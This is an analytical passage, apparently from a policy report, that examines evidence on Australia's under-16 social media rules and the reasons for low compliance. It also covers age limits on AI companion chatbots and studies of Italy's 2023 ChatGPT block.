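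Bursztyn and colleagues also used American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison group, which raised the estimate to 35%. But Americans aged 16 to 18 also use the platforms more than Australians of the same age, so this comparison probably overstates the effect. The true figure could be well below 27%.

A second survey, of 328 teenagers in April, asked what share of their peers would have to stay off the platforms before they would do so themselves. On average, 14- and 15-year-olds believed that 30% of their peers were staying off and said that 68% would have to before they would too. The answers were similar whether the question was about people of their age, their school year or their school.

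A hypothetical example shows how such preferences can undo a rule. Out of 100 teenagers, 15 will stay off social media whatever the others do, 40 will stay off if at least 60 of the 100 do, 25 will stay off if at least 85 do, and 20 will never stay off by choice. Suppose the platforms close the accounts of 70 of them, but anyone can easily open a new one. With 70 off, only the first two groups are willing to stay off, so the number drops to 55. That is below the 60 that the second group requires, so they go back too, leaving only 15 off.

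If the other 85 had all needed exactly 65, closing 70 accounts would have been enough, and the last 30 would have followed. People usually call this a tipping point. Each extra departure does little until the number passes a certain level, and then the rest leave on their own.

The measured preferences look more like the first example. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated what share of teenagers would be willing to stay off at each possible level of adherence. The only level that would sustain itself was about 15%. As a check, they asked the teenagers who were already staying off whether they would continue if only a third of their peers did, and 42% said no. Losing 42% of the 27% then staying off would also leave about 15%.

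On average, teenagers need two-thirds of all teenagers to leave before they will follow. People often take this to mean that the rest will follow once two-thirds have left, but at that point a large minority would still want more to go. In the invented example the average is 65 (counting "never" as 100), yet closing 90 accounts would not have a lasting effect. With 90 off, only 80 would be content to stay off, then 55, then 15. On the researchers' figures, a push that got two-thirds of teenagers off the platforms would probably fade too, unless it also changed what teenagers want.

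By June, the estimated share staying off had fallen from about 25% to about 5%. Bursztyn and colleagues predicted a decline, but they expected adherence to settle well above 5%. Either the stated preferences were too optimistic or something else was drawing teenagers back.

Status may partly explain why teenagers stay on the platforms. In the April survey, 44% of teenagers said people who stay off are less popular, and 5% said they are more popular. Bursztyn and colleagues contrast this with smoking, where connected groups of friends quit together and the remaining smokers ended up at the edge of their social circles. They also report that 14- and 15-year-olds who still used the platforms had about twice as many Instagram followers as those who did not. This is weak evidence of higher status, because people who have left Instagram would have fewer followers there anyway.

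They suggest setting the limit by school year instead of birthday. For the average 15-year-old in their survey, nearly four in ten classmates were already 16 and could use the platforms openly. They also favour time caps over a ban, and 72% of under-16s said they would prefer an app with built-in time controls. Bursztyn founded and runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it. Both own shares, though they state that the company had no part in the research.

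### Did the platforms check?

The rival explanation is that most children never had to decide whether to leave. In Bursztyn and colleagues' own survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed. eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
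| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |

The first and third reasons required no effort from the child. Where platforms did use face scans, the scans often failed. In a poll by the research company Pureprofile, reported in AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they were able to pass as older than 16.

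VPN use was rare, perhaps because it was rarely necessary, whereas the Americans whom Pornhub blocked completely had more reason to use one. Bursztyn and colleagues report a much higher Australian figure, 30%, but they asked about methods that teenagers had used or *seen others use*, so a whole class could report the same VPN user.

The two explanations differ on what should happen to children whose accounts the platforms do close. If use depends on friends, most of these children should soon return. eSafety's figures suggest that most did not, at least in the first three months. About 18 in every 100 children had an account closed because of the rules, and 3 to 4 in every 100 had lost an account and then opened a new one.

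On these figures, only about one closure in five led to a new account, which favours the enforcement explanation. But some children may not have opened a new account because they still had accounts on other platforms. Most of those who lost every account kept using the platforms without one, so closing accounts did not remove their wish to use them.

The best evidence for the tipping-point argument is the fall in adherence between April and June. If weak age checks alone explained the low adherence, it should have stayed steady, or risen as the platforms removed more accounts. The fall is hard to explain unless teenagers were deciding to go back. But they could go back only because the platforms let them, and some may have taken a few months to discover that a false birth date still worked.

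Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 15% of those who thought that none of their five closest friends used the platforms did so themselves, compared with 86% of those who thought that all five did. This is limited evidence that friends influence each other's use, because friends tend to be alike, their parents often have similar rules, and some teenagers assume that their friends do whatever they do. The same pattern would probably have appeared before Australia's rules, and so would the social reasons that teenagers gave for staying on the platforms, such as having friends there.

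Bursztyn and colleagues say the social environment has barely changed, but eSafety found some change in children's beliefs. The share who thought most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

If the tipping-point argument is right, such beliefs should make it easier for children to leave social media. But the beliefs may only reflect months of news coverage, and they could soon change back if children see that their friends are still online.

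Weak enforcement seems the better explanation for the first three months, when half of the children who kept accounts had not had to show their age. The friends argument is more useful as a warning about later months. If platforms close many more accounts but let children open new ones easily, the gains may fade within months. If platforms also prevent new accounts, the share of friends that teenagers would want to see leave first matters much less.

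The government has defended the rules by comparing them to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison helps its case in one way, because American teenagers also drink with friends, yet a drinking age of 21 cut drinking by several percentage points without most of their friends having to stop first.

But a shop assistant can at least see who is buying the beer. A platform that never asks for proof of age is more like the Massachusetts tobacco shops before enforcement began, most of which sold to minors. DiFranza's argument that refusals matter only once very few willing sellers are left may apply to platforms too, since a child who loses TikTok but keeps Instagram can still talk to most of the same people.

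### Investigations, larger fines and the High Court

eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026. When the government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine, it had not yet fined any platform, as The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban* points out. The bill passed the House of Representatives on 1 July, two days after the government introduced it (Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026) gives the dates), and a Senate committee backed it in August.

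By October the higher maximum penalty of A$109.2 million was in force, according to *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg interview. The figure announced in June was A$99 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the law sets the maximum in penalty units, and the bill raised it from 30,000 to 60,000 units, so the difference probably reflects a rise in the value of a unit.

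The new powers to gather evidence may matter more than the size of the fine. To win a case, eSafety has to show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and most of the evidence is inside the company. eSafety can now demand documents and question current and former employees. It can also demand documents from app stores and companies that sell age checks to verify what platforms tell it.

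On 19 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected eSafety to take all five services to the Federal Court, but it had not yet filed a case. Meta says it is complying. It uses AI to look for signs of age in posts and profiles, such as birthday parties and school grades, and wants operating systems or app stores to supply a single age signal. This would help with children who are never asked their age, as long as the phone has the right age recorded.

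In November Parliament passed a separate law, the Digital Duty of Care, which could expose technology companies to fines in the billions for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Unlike a rule about accounts, this law may give platforms a reason to protect the under-16s who still use them.

On 3 November the High Court, Australia's highest court, began a two-day hearing of two challenges to the age limit. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the law takes away young people's implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit makes a similar argument and adds that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. Its lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge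 airs in court* (2026).

Two 15-year-olds were plaintiffs at first but withdrew because they might have had to pay legal costs. One of them, Noah Jones, had turned 16 by the time of the hearing, so the limit no longer applied to him.

eSafety scheduled a second follow-up survey for June and July 2026 and others for the end of 2026 and 2027. The government's formal review of the law must begin before December 2027. The later surveys may matter most for the youngest children, since smoking in New South Wales also fell first among the youngest teenagers. Bursztyn and colleagues think that something similar could happen here, because children who reach their teens without ever having had an account may need fewer of their friends to stay off.

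## Who loses sight of the use: parents, providers, regulators and researchers

After Australia's under-16 rules began, most children kept using social media, but fewer of their parents knew about it. About one in ten of the children who still had an account had kept it with a parent's help, so in some cases a parent knew more than the platform did.

### What parents knew

eSafety asked each parent whether their child had used social media in the past four weeks, and compared the reply with the child's own. The table covers parents whose children said they had used it, and gives the percentage who didn't know. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

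| Parents of | Before the rules | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| All children aged 10 to 15 | 23.3 | 33.3* |
| Girls | 20.2 | 33.2* |
| Boys | 26.6 | 33.7 |
| Children aged 10 to 12 | 35.4 | 49.1* |
| Children aged 13 to 15 | 13.8 | 20.9 |

eSafety concludes that awareness fell only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. That is a little too neat. The share who didn't know also rose by about 7 points among parents of boys and of older children. With a few hundred parents in each group, a rise of that size didn't pass the strict 1% significance test that eSafety used. Overall, about 226 parents didn't know, up from 164.

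Parents who had some idea also became less sure. The share answering "yes, definitely" fell from 67.6% to 52.2%, while the share answering "I think so" rose from 9.1% to 14.5%.

Some children may now hide their use. One parent wrote that a child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Parents may also ask less because they assume the law has dealt with the matter. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, eSafety's academic partner, raises both possibilities without choosing between them. eSafety adds that publicity before the rules may have made parents unusually alert during the first survey. Some parents may also have known about their child's use but hesitated to tell a government regulator, although the law doesn't penalise parents.

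Other explanations fit less well. The share of parents who didn't know rose more for girls, whose frequency of use hadn't changed, than for boys, who were using social media less often than before. If parents knew less because there was less use to notice, the rise should have been larger for boys. Parents' awareness of their children's games, messaging and AI chatbots stayed the same, but it should also have fallen if parents were paying less attention in general. The group of users changed little, shrinking from 703 children to 680. If the missing 23 had all had parents who knew, the share who didn't know would have risen only to 24.1%.

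Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported fewer arguments about social media, but the children didn't. Some of those parents may be arguing less because they see less of their children's social media use.

Surveys of parents can make a rule look more effective than it is, because a parent who doesn't know about an account will report that the child has none. eSafety surveyed 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February for *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Their answers put the share of children with an account at 49.7% before the rules and 31.3% afterwards, a fall of 18 points, whereas the children in the other survey reported a fall of 10. The two surveys covered different ages and months, and the parents had to recall the earlier figure, so these differences may explain much of the gap.

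### What providers can no longer do

Services usually attach their protections for young users to accounts, so a child who keeps watching without an account loses them.

On 10 December 2025, YouTube signed out the users it believed to be under 16, who can still watch without an account. YouTube says they lost its "Take a Break" and bedtime reminders, which had been on by default. Parents who had supervised a child's account can no longer choose a content setting or block channels. YouTube Kids, a separate service for younger children, did not change.

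In eSafety's survey, 10 in 100 children had lost all their accounts but still used at least one platform. About 34 in 100 children already used the platforms without an account of their own before the rules began, and about 39 in 100 did three months later.

YouTube argues that the law makes children less safe. AAP's *Kids expected to be on social media after ban kicks in* reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, called it "outright weird" that the company kept reminding people its service wasn't safe. She has a point, since the rules don't appear to stop YouTube from giving every signed-out viewer in Australia the reminders and content limits it gives teenagers. Adults who watch signed out would get them too, which is presumably why the company might not want to do this.

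The government argues that much of the risk comes from having an account. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* describes the aim as protecting children from pressures and risks they face while logged in. A child who can't log in to YouTube can't like videos, subscribe to channels or post. But Meta, quoted in Invezz's *Meta deletes 550000 accounts as Australia enforces child social media ban* (2026), pointed out that platforms still use algorithms to choose what signed-out teenagers see, though with less personal tailoring. Meta competes with those platforms, and YouTube opposed the law, so neither is neutral. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by comparing what the same service recommends to a supervised 13-year-old and to a signed-out viewer who watches the same videos.

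Signing out is only one way to lose the protections, and the loss depends on what the service believes about the user.

| How the child uses the service | What the service believes | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed out | Nothing definite about age | Those that apply to every signed-out viewer |
| On a parent's account | The user is an adult | Only limits the parent has set on that account |
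| With a false age of 16 or 17 | The user is an older teenager | Those for that age |
| With a false age of 18 or over | The user is an adult | None based on age |
| Through a VPN, with the true age | The user is a child in another country | Possibly all those for that age |

Some services also alert a parent when a child seems to be at risk of self-harm. The alert works only if the service recognises the account as a child's and has linked it to a parent, so it fails in most of these cases.

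About 16% of the children surveyed still had an account that falsely listed their age as 16 or over. Some had probably lied about their age before the rules took effect. But the rules also gave a 14-year-old who had listed their true age a strong reason to change it, because they would otherwise lose the account.

The platforms' own checks sometimes made their records worse. eSafety's March compliance report found that some platforms sent messages encouraging users whose stated age was already under 16 to take an age check, and that some let children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. A platform that had a child's true age before the rules could therefore end up with a false one that its own check seemed to confirm.

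### What regulators can learn from removed accounts

In January 2026, eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* described what platforms had done by mid-December, and the agency's head said she was "very pleased" with the preliminary results. By March, eSafety was warning people not to judge compliance by the 4.7 million figure.

It gave several reasons. One child may have several accounts on several platforms. Platforms also had to close dormant accounts, so that a child who lost an active account could not switch to an old one. And where one account gives access to several services, a platform may have counted a child as restricted from a service the child had never tried to use.

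The children's survey shows that the number of accounts platforms removed or restricted is a poor measure of use. A little over a million children aged 10 to 15 had an account before the rules, so the count comes to more than four accounts per child. Three months later, only about 200,000 fewer children had an account, which means platforms removed or restricted roughly 23 accounts for every child who no longer had one. Some of the accounts belonged to children under 10, but that can't explain a ratio this high.

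A later count is even harder to interpret. Between mid-December and early March, platforms blocked more than 300,000 further accounts, including new ones that under-age users had created or tried to create. The count would therefore rise if platforms got better at catching children or if more children tried to come back.

Meta's total is ambiguous in the same way. Meta (2026) reported 750,000 removals up to the end of June, and by November its total had doubled to 1.5 million (Smalley, 2026, *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*). That is more than twice the estimated number of accounts that 10- to 15-year-olds were using on Facebook and Instagram before the rules. Meta credits better detection, which may well be right, but Wells still said that there were "far too many kids on social media".

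Removals can also rise while use is rising. In August, data from the parental-control app Qustodio showed under-16s' use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat increasing, according to CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026). Use could still be slightly lower than before the rules began, if it dropped at first and then partly recovered.

Counts can also exaggerate displacement. In January eSafety found that downloads of other apps had surged without a matching rise in their use. Many children had probably installed an alternative just in case and never used it regularly.

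A platform's own records are a poor basis for estimating how many under-16s still use it and for how long. The law requires a platform to remove an account once it knows that the holder is under 16, so its records should show almost no under-16s however many still use it. A regulator that wants a useful estimate has to get it from outside the platform or from an audit of a random sample of accounts.

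### What teenagers tell researchers

Researchers can ask children directly, but children may lie about something they aren't supposed to do. The evidence is clearest for smoking, because a urine test can check their answers.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Self-Reported Smoking Prevalence in Korean Adolescents*, studied 1,058 pupils at 13 South Korean high schools. The pupils first took the usual anonymous national survey, in which 7.9% said they had smoked in the past 30 days. About two weeks later, the researchers asked again after telling them that a urine test would follow. They classed pupils as smokers if they now admitted smoking or if their urine contained enough cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. By this measure 11.3% smoked, and 37.5% of those smokers had denied it in the first survey. Only 1% of non-smokers had claimed to smoke. Answers about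 drinking also changed, but answers about height didn't.

The same paper gives results from the United States and Canada, where teenagers hid smoking more than adults did.

| Country | Ages | Smokers who denied smoking |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12–17 | 39.9% |
| United States | 18–25 | 10.6% |
| Canada | 12–19 | 18.4% |
| Canada | 20–79 | 8.0% |

An age limit that made people less honest could explain this, but teenagers also have parents to hide their smoking from, and many smoke too rarely to think of themselves as smokers. In the Korean study, pupils who feared that their answers might reach teachers or parents were no more likely to lie. Pupils with few or no friends who smoked were much more likely to lie, although the size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had only 120 smokers. The pupils seem to have hidden their smoking more because it was unusual among their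 friends than because they feared punishment.

Other studies differ on how common it is to deny use. In *Refinement of cg05575921 demethylation response in nascent smoking*, more than half of the adolescents with cotinine in their blood denied recent nicotine use, even though the researchers had told them about the tests. *Assessing tobacco use in Swedish young adults from self-report and urinary cotinine* found little under-reporting, though its participants were older. For illegal drugs, *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites an American study in which most 12- to 17-year-olds reported recent use accurately.

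*Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing* found that some young people later deny drug use they had reported, and that hair tests are too unreliable to check such reports in the general population.

There is less direct evidence on under-age drinking. *Self-Reported Alcohol Use and Abuse by Arrestees* (Martin, Bryant and Fitzgerald, 2001) examined whether Americans under 21 under-report their drinking because it is illegal. Among people under arrest, 54% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 73% of 21- to 25-year-olds said they had drunk in the past month. A national household survey showed a similar rise with age, from 32% to 65%, and Martin and colleagues concluded that reporting bias was unlikely to explain it. But both surveys relied on self-reports from people under the same law, so both could contain the same bias. The jump at 21 in alcohol found in the blood of drivers killed in crashes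 is much better evidence that the age difference is real.

Adults under-report legal drinking too. Over twenty years, American alcohol sales were 3.3 times what people reported drinking, according to *Methylation Biomarker of Chronic Heavy Alcohol Consumption*. If the under-reporting is steady, surveys underestimate how much people drink but get percentage changes about right. They can get those changes wrong if a rule changes how honestly people answer.

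In eSafety's survey, the share of children who used a restricted platform fell by about four percentage points. If one in 20 users had started to deny their use, that would explain the whole fall. To explain the fall in account holding the same way, one in five account holders would have had to start lying, which is much harder to believe. The randomised question that Bursztyn and colleagues used also suggests that few Australian teenagers lied about their use, and teenagers face no penalty for admitting it. Still, the Korean result is a reason to keep checking. Fewer Australian children now think that most people their age use social media, and those who still use it may become less willing to admit it if they feel unusual.

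eSafety's planned phone tracking could serve the same purpose as the urine test, but children with something to hide are probably the least likely to agree to it.

Researchers who use web traffic instead face the same problem as in the American studies of adult websites, because a VPN makes viewing appear to come from somewhere else. The error is probably small in Australia so far, since only about 3 in 100 of the children surveyed had used a VPN to keep an account. It would grow if the platforms' checks improved enough that more children turned to VPNs.

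### Whether unseen use does more harm

The American college presidents who complained that the drinking age had driven drinking out of sight assumed that unseen drinking was worse. Meta similarly claims that young people who use social media without a parent's knowledge are harder to support. This is plausible, since parents can't help with a problem they don't know about, but the claim also serves Meta's interests.

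The Australian survey can be used to estimate roughly how much more harmful unseen use would have to be to cancel out the fall in use. Before the rules, 539 of the 803 children used social media and had a parent who knew or thought they did, and 164 used it without their parent knowing. Three months later the numbers were 454 and 226, so 85 fewer children used it in view of a parent and 62 more used it out of view. If use in view does one unit of harm per child and use out of view does *u* units, total harm falls only if *u* is below about 1.4 (85/62).

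This calculation counts every child's use equally, but unseen use may be lighter because a child has to fit it in when nobody is watching. It also assumes that the parent's ignorance causes the added harm.

Comparing children whose parents know with those whose parents don't would not measure *u*, because parents who don't know have younger children on average and may differ in many other ways. It would be better to follow the same children as their parents lose track, and ask whether those who ran into trouble online told an adult, and how soon.

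Researchers could use errors in face scans to study the effects of losing an account. A scan may estimate one 15-year-old's age as just above 16 and a similar 15-year-old's as just below, so that only the second loses the account. If researchers compared many children just above the cutoff with many just below it, later differences between the groups would mostly reflect the loss of the account and its protections. Platforms would have to share the scan results, and children who opened new accounts would blur the comparison.

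eSafety's first follow-up left most online harms, such as bullying, to later surveys. eSafety also watches for trends in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s. These need careful handling, because a child who isn't supposed to be on a platform may be less willing to report what happened there. Complaints could then fall while abuse stayed the same or rose. The school and health records that eSafety plans to link to its survey don't have this weakness to the same degree, since a drop in attendance appears in them whether or not the child has told anyone the reason.

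## Age limits on AI chatbots: the rules, and what users did when access was cut

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one at least once, and 52% did so at least a few times a month (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Rand, a research organisation, asked a narrower question and found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

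American legislators and some companies have begun to restrict minors' use of AI chatbots. The evidence on what people do when they lose access to a chatbot comes mainly from two cases. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023.

### What the rules restrict

| Rule | Status | What changes for minors |
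|---|---|---|
| New York's law | Signed 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Chatbots must drop about a dozen features |
| GUARD Act | Bill in the US Senate | No access to AI companions |
| California's law | Signed September 2026 | Companies must assess and reduce risks to children, and pass an independent audit |
| Character.AI's own limit | In force since 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat |

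Under New York's law, a companion chatbot may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is a real person or has emotions, or claim a personal, romantic or professional relationship with them. The law also bars unprompted emotional questions, flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that encourage self-harm or secrecy. Companies must check users' ages and offer at least one method that doesn't rely only on government identification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court case could force the company to shut the chatbot down.

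A 15-year-old in New York can therefore keep using a chatbot, provided it behaves differently. Usage figures alone can't show whether the law is working. The time teenagers spend with chatbots might not fall even if the law succeeds, and a drop in use of the best-known ones might only mean that teenagers have moved to an app that still flatters them.

Enforcement may also be difficult because several of the categories are broad or undefined. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a sad teenager could arguably be claiming an emotion.

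The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would go further and bar minors from AI companions. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either (a) shows lasting affection for the user or takes part in conversations where the user discloses emotions, or (b) keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The bill does not cover chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as a shop's returns policy.

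This definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may or may not meet it. A company might be able to keep its teenage users by making its assistant more impersonal with them. The ban would then work much like New York's list of features.

The bill would close some of the gaps that weakened Australia's social media rules. Everyone who uses a companion would need an account, so children couldn't carry on without signing in. Companies would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect and reopen it only after a check showed the user was an adult. They couldn't rely on a stated birth date, or assume a user was an adult because an adult used the same device or internet connection. They would have to repeat the checks periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

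A child could still borrow an account that a parent had verified. The repeat checks would catch this only if they came while the child was using the account, and even then the parent might be willing to pass them.

The effect of these rules depends largely on how companies treat people who never complete an age check. The Senate bill would deny them access. In New York, companies could switch off the listed features for everyone until a check shows that the user is an adult, so a child would gain nothing by avoiding the check. If companies instead leave the features on until they have reason to think a user is a minor, the result could resemble the first months of Australia's law, when half of the children who kept their accounts had not been asked to prove their age.

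California's law puts duties on developers but sets no age limit on access. Eight states have also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their existing consumer protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT has hurt children and deceived adults.

### Character.AI before and after November 2025

Character.AI's users can talk to more than 10 million characters, most of them invented by other users. The service had over 20 million monthly users and a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe, though it also hosted characters from preschool programmes such as Cocomelon. The company put average use at 75 minutes a day and said more than half of its users were Gen Z or Gen Alpha. Gen Z includes people in their late twenties, so that doesn't show how many were minors.

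The best description of its young users covers only the most enthusiastic. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 members of the company's official group on Discord, a chat service. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created their own characters. The paper describes three broad reasons for using the chatbots: to calm or comfort themselves, to play and write stories, and to try out identities.

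Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in stages. It first gave teenagers a version that limited romantic and other mature conversations. In October 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators following the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It capped their conversations at two hours a day until the restriction took full effect on 25 November, and said it was building a different experience for them.

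Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied how users react when a company alters or withdraws an AI companion. They compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026, including Character.AI's limits for minors. For 19 of them, they analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from the relevant Reddit forums, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used three other forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for general shifts in mood.

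Right after a change, posts expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts became more common, and words associated with grief became more intense. The reaction was stronger on several measures when the change took away something users relied on to keep up the relationship, and when the company offered no help with the transition. Companies offered help in only 8 of the 30 cases. It included refunds, links to mental health support and ways to export old conversations.

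These results are a reason to take abrupt cut-offs seriously, but they say little about how Character.AI's age limit affected minors:

- The estimates average over many kinds of change, including whole services that closed and new versions of a model. Most affected adults as well as minors, or only adults.
- Unless users had lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. The average is therefore for changes that upset people.
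- The forums are open to anyone, so distress could rise because upset users arrived to protest while contented ones stayed quiet.
- Software classified the posts with an accuracy of about 90%. If 10 of every 1,000 posts express suicidal thoughts and the software is right nine times out of ten about every kind of post, it flags 9 of those 10 and 99 others. A wave of posts that mourn a chatbot in dramatic language could raise the count.

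Other research supports the idea that some teenagers are attached enough to chatbots to suffer. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model judged, from their wording, to be by people aged 13 to 17. The posters described guilt, grief and distress over chatbots that they knew were artificial, and treated outages and new versions as events in a relationship. Because the researchers searched for terms connected with attachment and overuse, their sample illustrates strong attachment but cannot show how common it is.

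People who stop using something they depend on often feel worse at first, so distress isn't evidence that the age limit did more harm than good, either. A two-week window is too short to show whether they later felt better. Following the same teenagers for a year would have been useful, including those who used Character.AI only occasionally and may hardly have noticed the limit.

### Where Character.AI's teenagers could go

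None of these studies measured how much time teenagers spent with chatbots before and after November 2025, on Character.AI or anywhere else. Character.AI couldn't tell from its own records which teenagers had quit and which had claimed to be 18 or moved to another app. Tencent's figures for minors' accounts have the same limitation.

Teenagers who left Character.AI had many popular alternatives. Do and colleagues searched Google's app store and found 152 apps that people could use for companionship, 79 of them with at least a million downloads. These include general assistants as well as apps built for companionship. Unless the other apps also checked ages, most of them were still open to teenagers after Character.AI's decision.

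There is a little evidence that people switch platforms. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, many of whom tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Switching was the only way they could continue, whereas Character.AI users under 18 could also try to pass as adults.

How well another app replaces the first probably depends on why the teenager used the first one. For writing stories, a general assistant may do nearly as well. A teenager attached to one character after months of conversation has more to lose by moving and more reason to try to get back in. Some of those who mainly wanted entertainment may have gone to games or videos instead. Of the three groups that Blake and colleagues describe, the story writers might therefore respond to an age limit by switching to another chatbot, the attached users by evading the limit,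 and the entertainment seekers by switching to another kind of product, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The evidence from Italy is better measured, but it concerns adults. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users of all ages in Italy until 28 April.

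Economists used Italy's block on ChatGPT to study programmers, whose work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, leaves a time-stamped public record. They compared Italian programmers with those in countries that kept ChatGPT (a difference-in-differences design). The earliest result attracted the most attention. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

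The 50% figure is fragile. It covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of them published a release, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such Italians, so the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Of the eight combinations of outcome and group tested over those two days, only this one showed a statistically significant effect of the block.

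A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers to compare the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output. Programmers with newer accounts became slightly more productive, and more of the changes they proposed to projects were accepted. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had given beginners code whose faults they couldn't recognise, or had distracted them.

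In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it.

| Period | Change in Italian programmers' output |
|---|---|
| First week of the block | −7.9%* |
| Second week | −2.9% |
| Third week | −0.7% |
| Fourth week | −7.4% |
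| Whole block | −6.4%* |
| Four weeks after it ended | −0.7% |

(An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Output returned to about its earlier level once access was restored. Among the quarter of programmers with the newest accounts, output fell by 15.2% during the block, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for beginners.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the short window Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. That explanation is weak, because Bonabi and colleagues found their largest fall in the first week, which both studies cover. The two papers also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, so someone who went from ten contributions to nine would show no change. But they report broadly similar results when they count contributions. The choice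 of comparison countries may also matter. For now, even the direction of the effect on beginners is uncertain.

### Evasion and switching in Italy

Neither team could observe who was still using ChatGPT, so both relied on indirect signs. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Google searches about VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries (synthetic control). On the first working day, VPN searches rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 scale, but the rise had faded by the end of the week. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, while use of its bridges, which are harder for websites and networks to block, rose by about 9% over the week.

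Italians clearly looked for ways round the block within a day or two. It is unknown how many succeeded, because the later fall in searches is ambiguous, as it was after the American laws on adult websites. Tor use rose, which shows that some people did more than search, but few people use Tor.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs had little effect on their results, because the estimates were similar for the first week alone, when they assume few people had started using one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that people may have started sooner. If many programmers did get around the block, the 6.4% fall understates the effect on those who actually lost access to ChatGPT.

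The 6.4% average fall in output also includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If half of the programmers had been using it, the users' output fell by about 13%. If only a fifth had, the users' output fell by 32%.

The two teams disagree about whether Italians had another chatbot to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard launched in the EU in July 2023 and Claude in Europe in May 2024, both well after the block. The second account is more convincing because it gives dates, although Italians could have used a VPN to reach these chatbots too.

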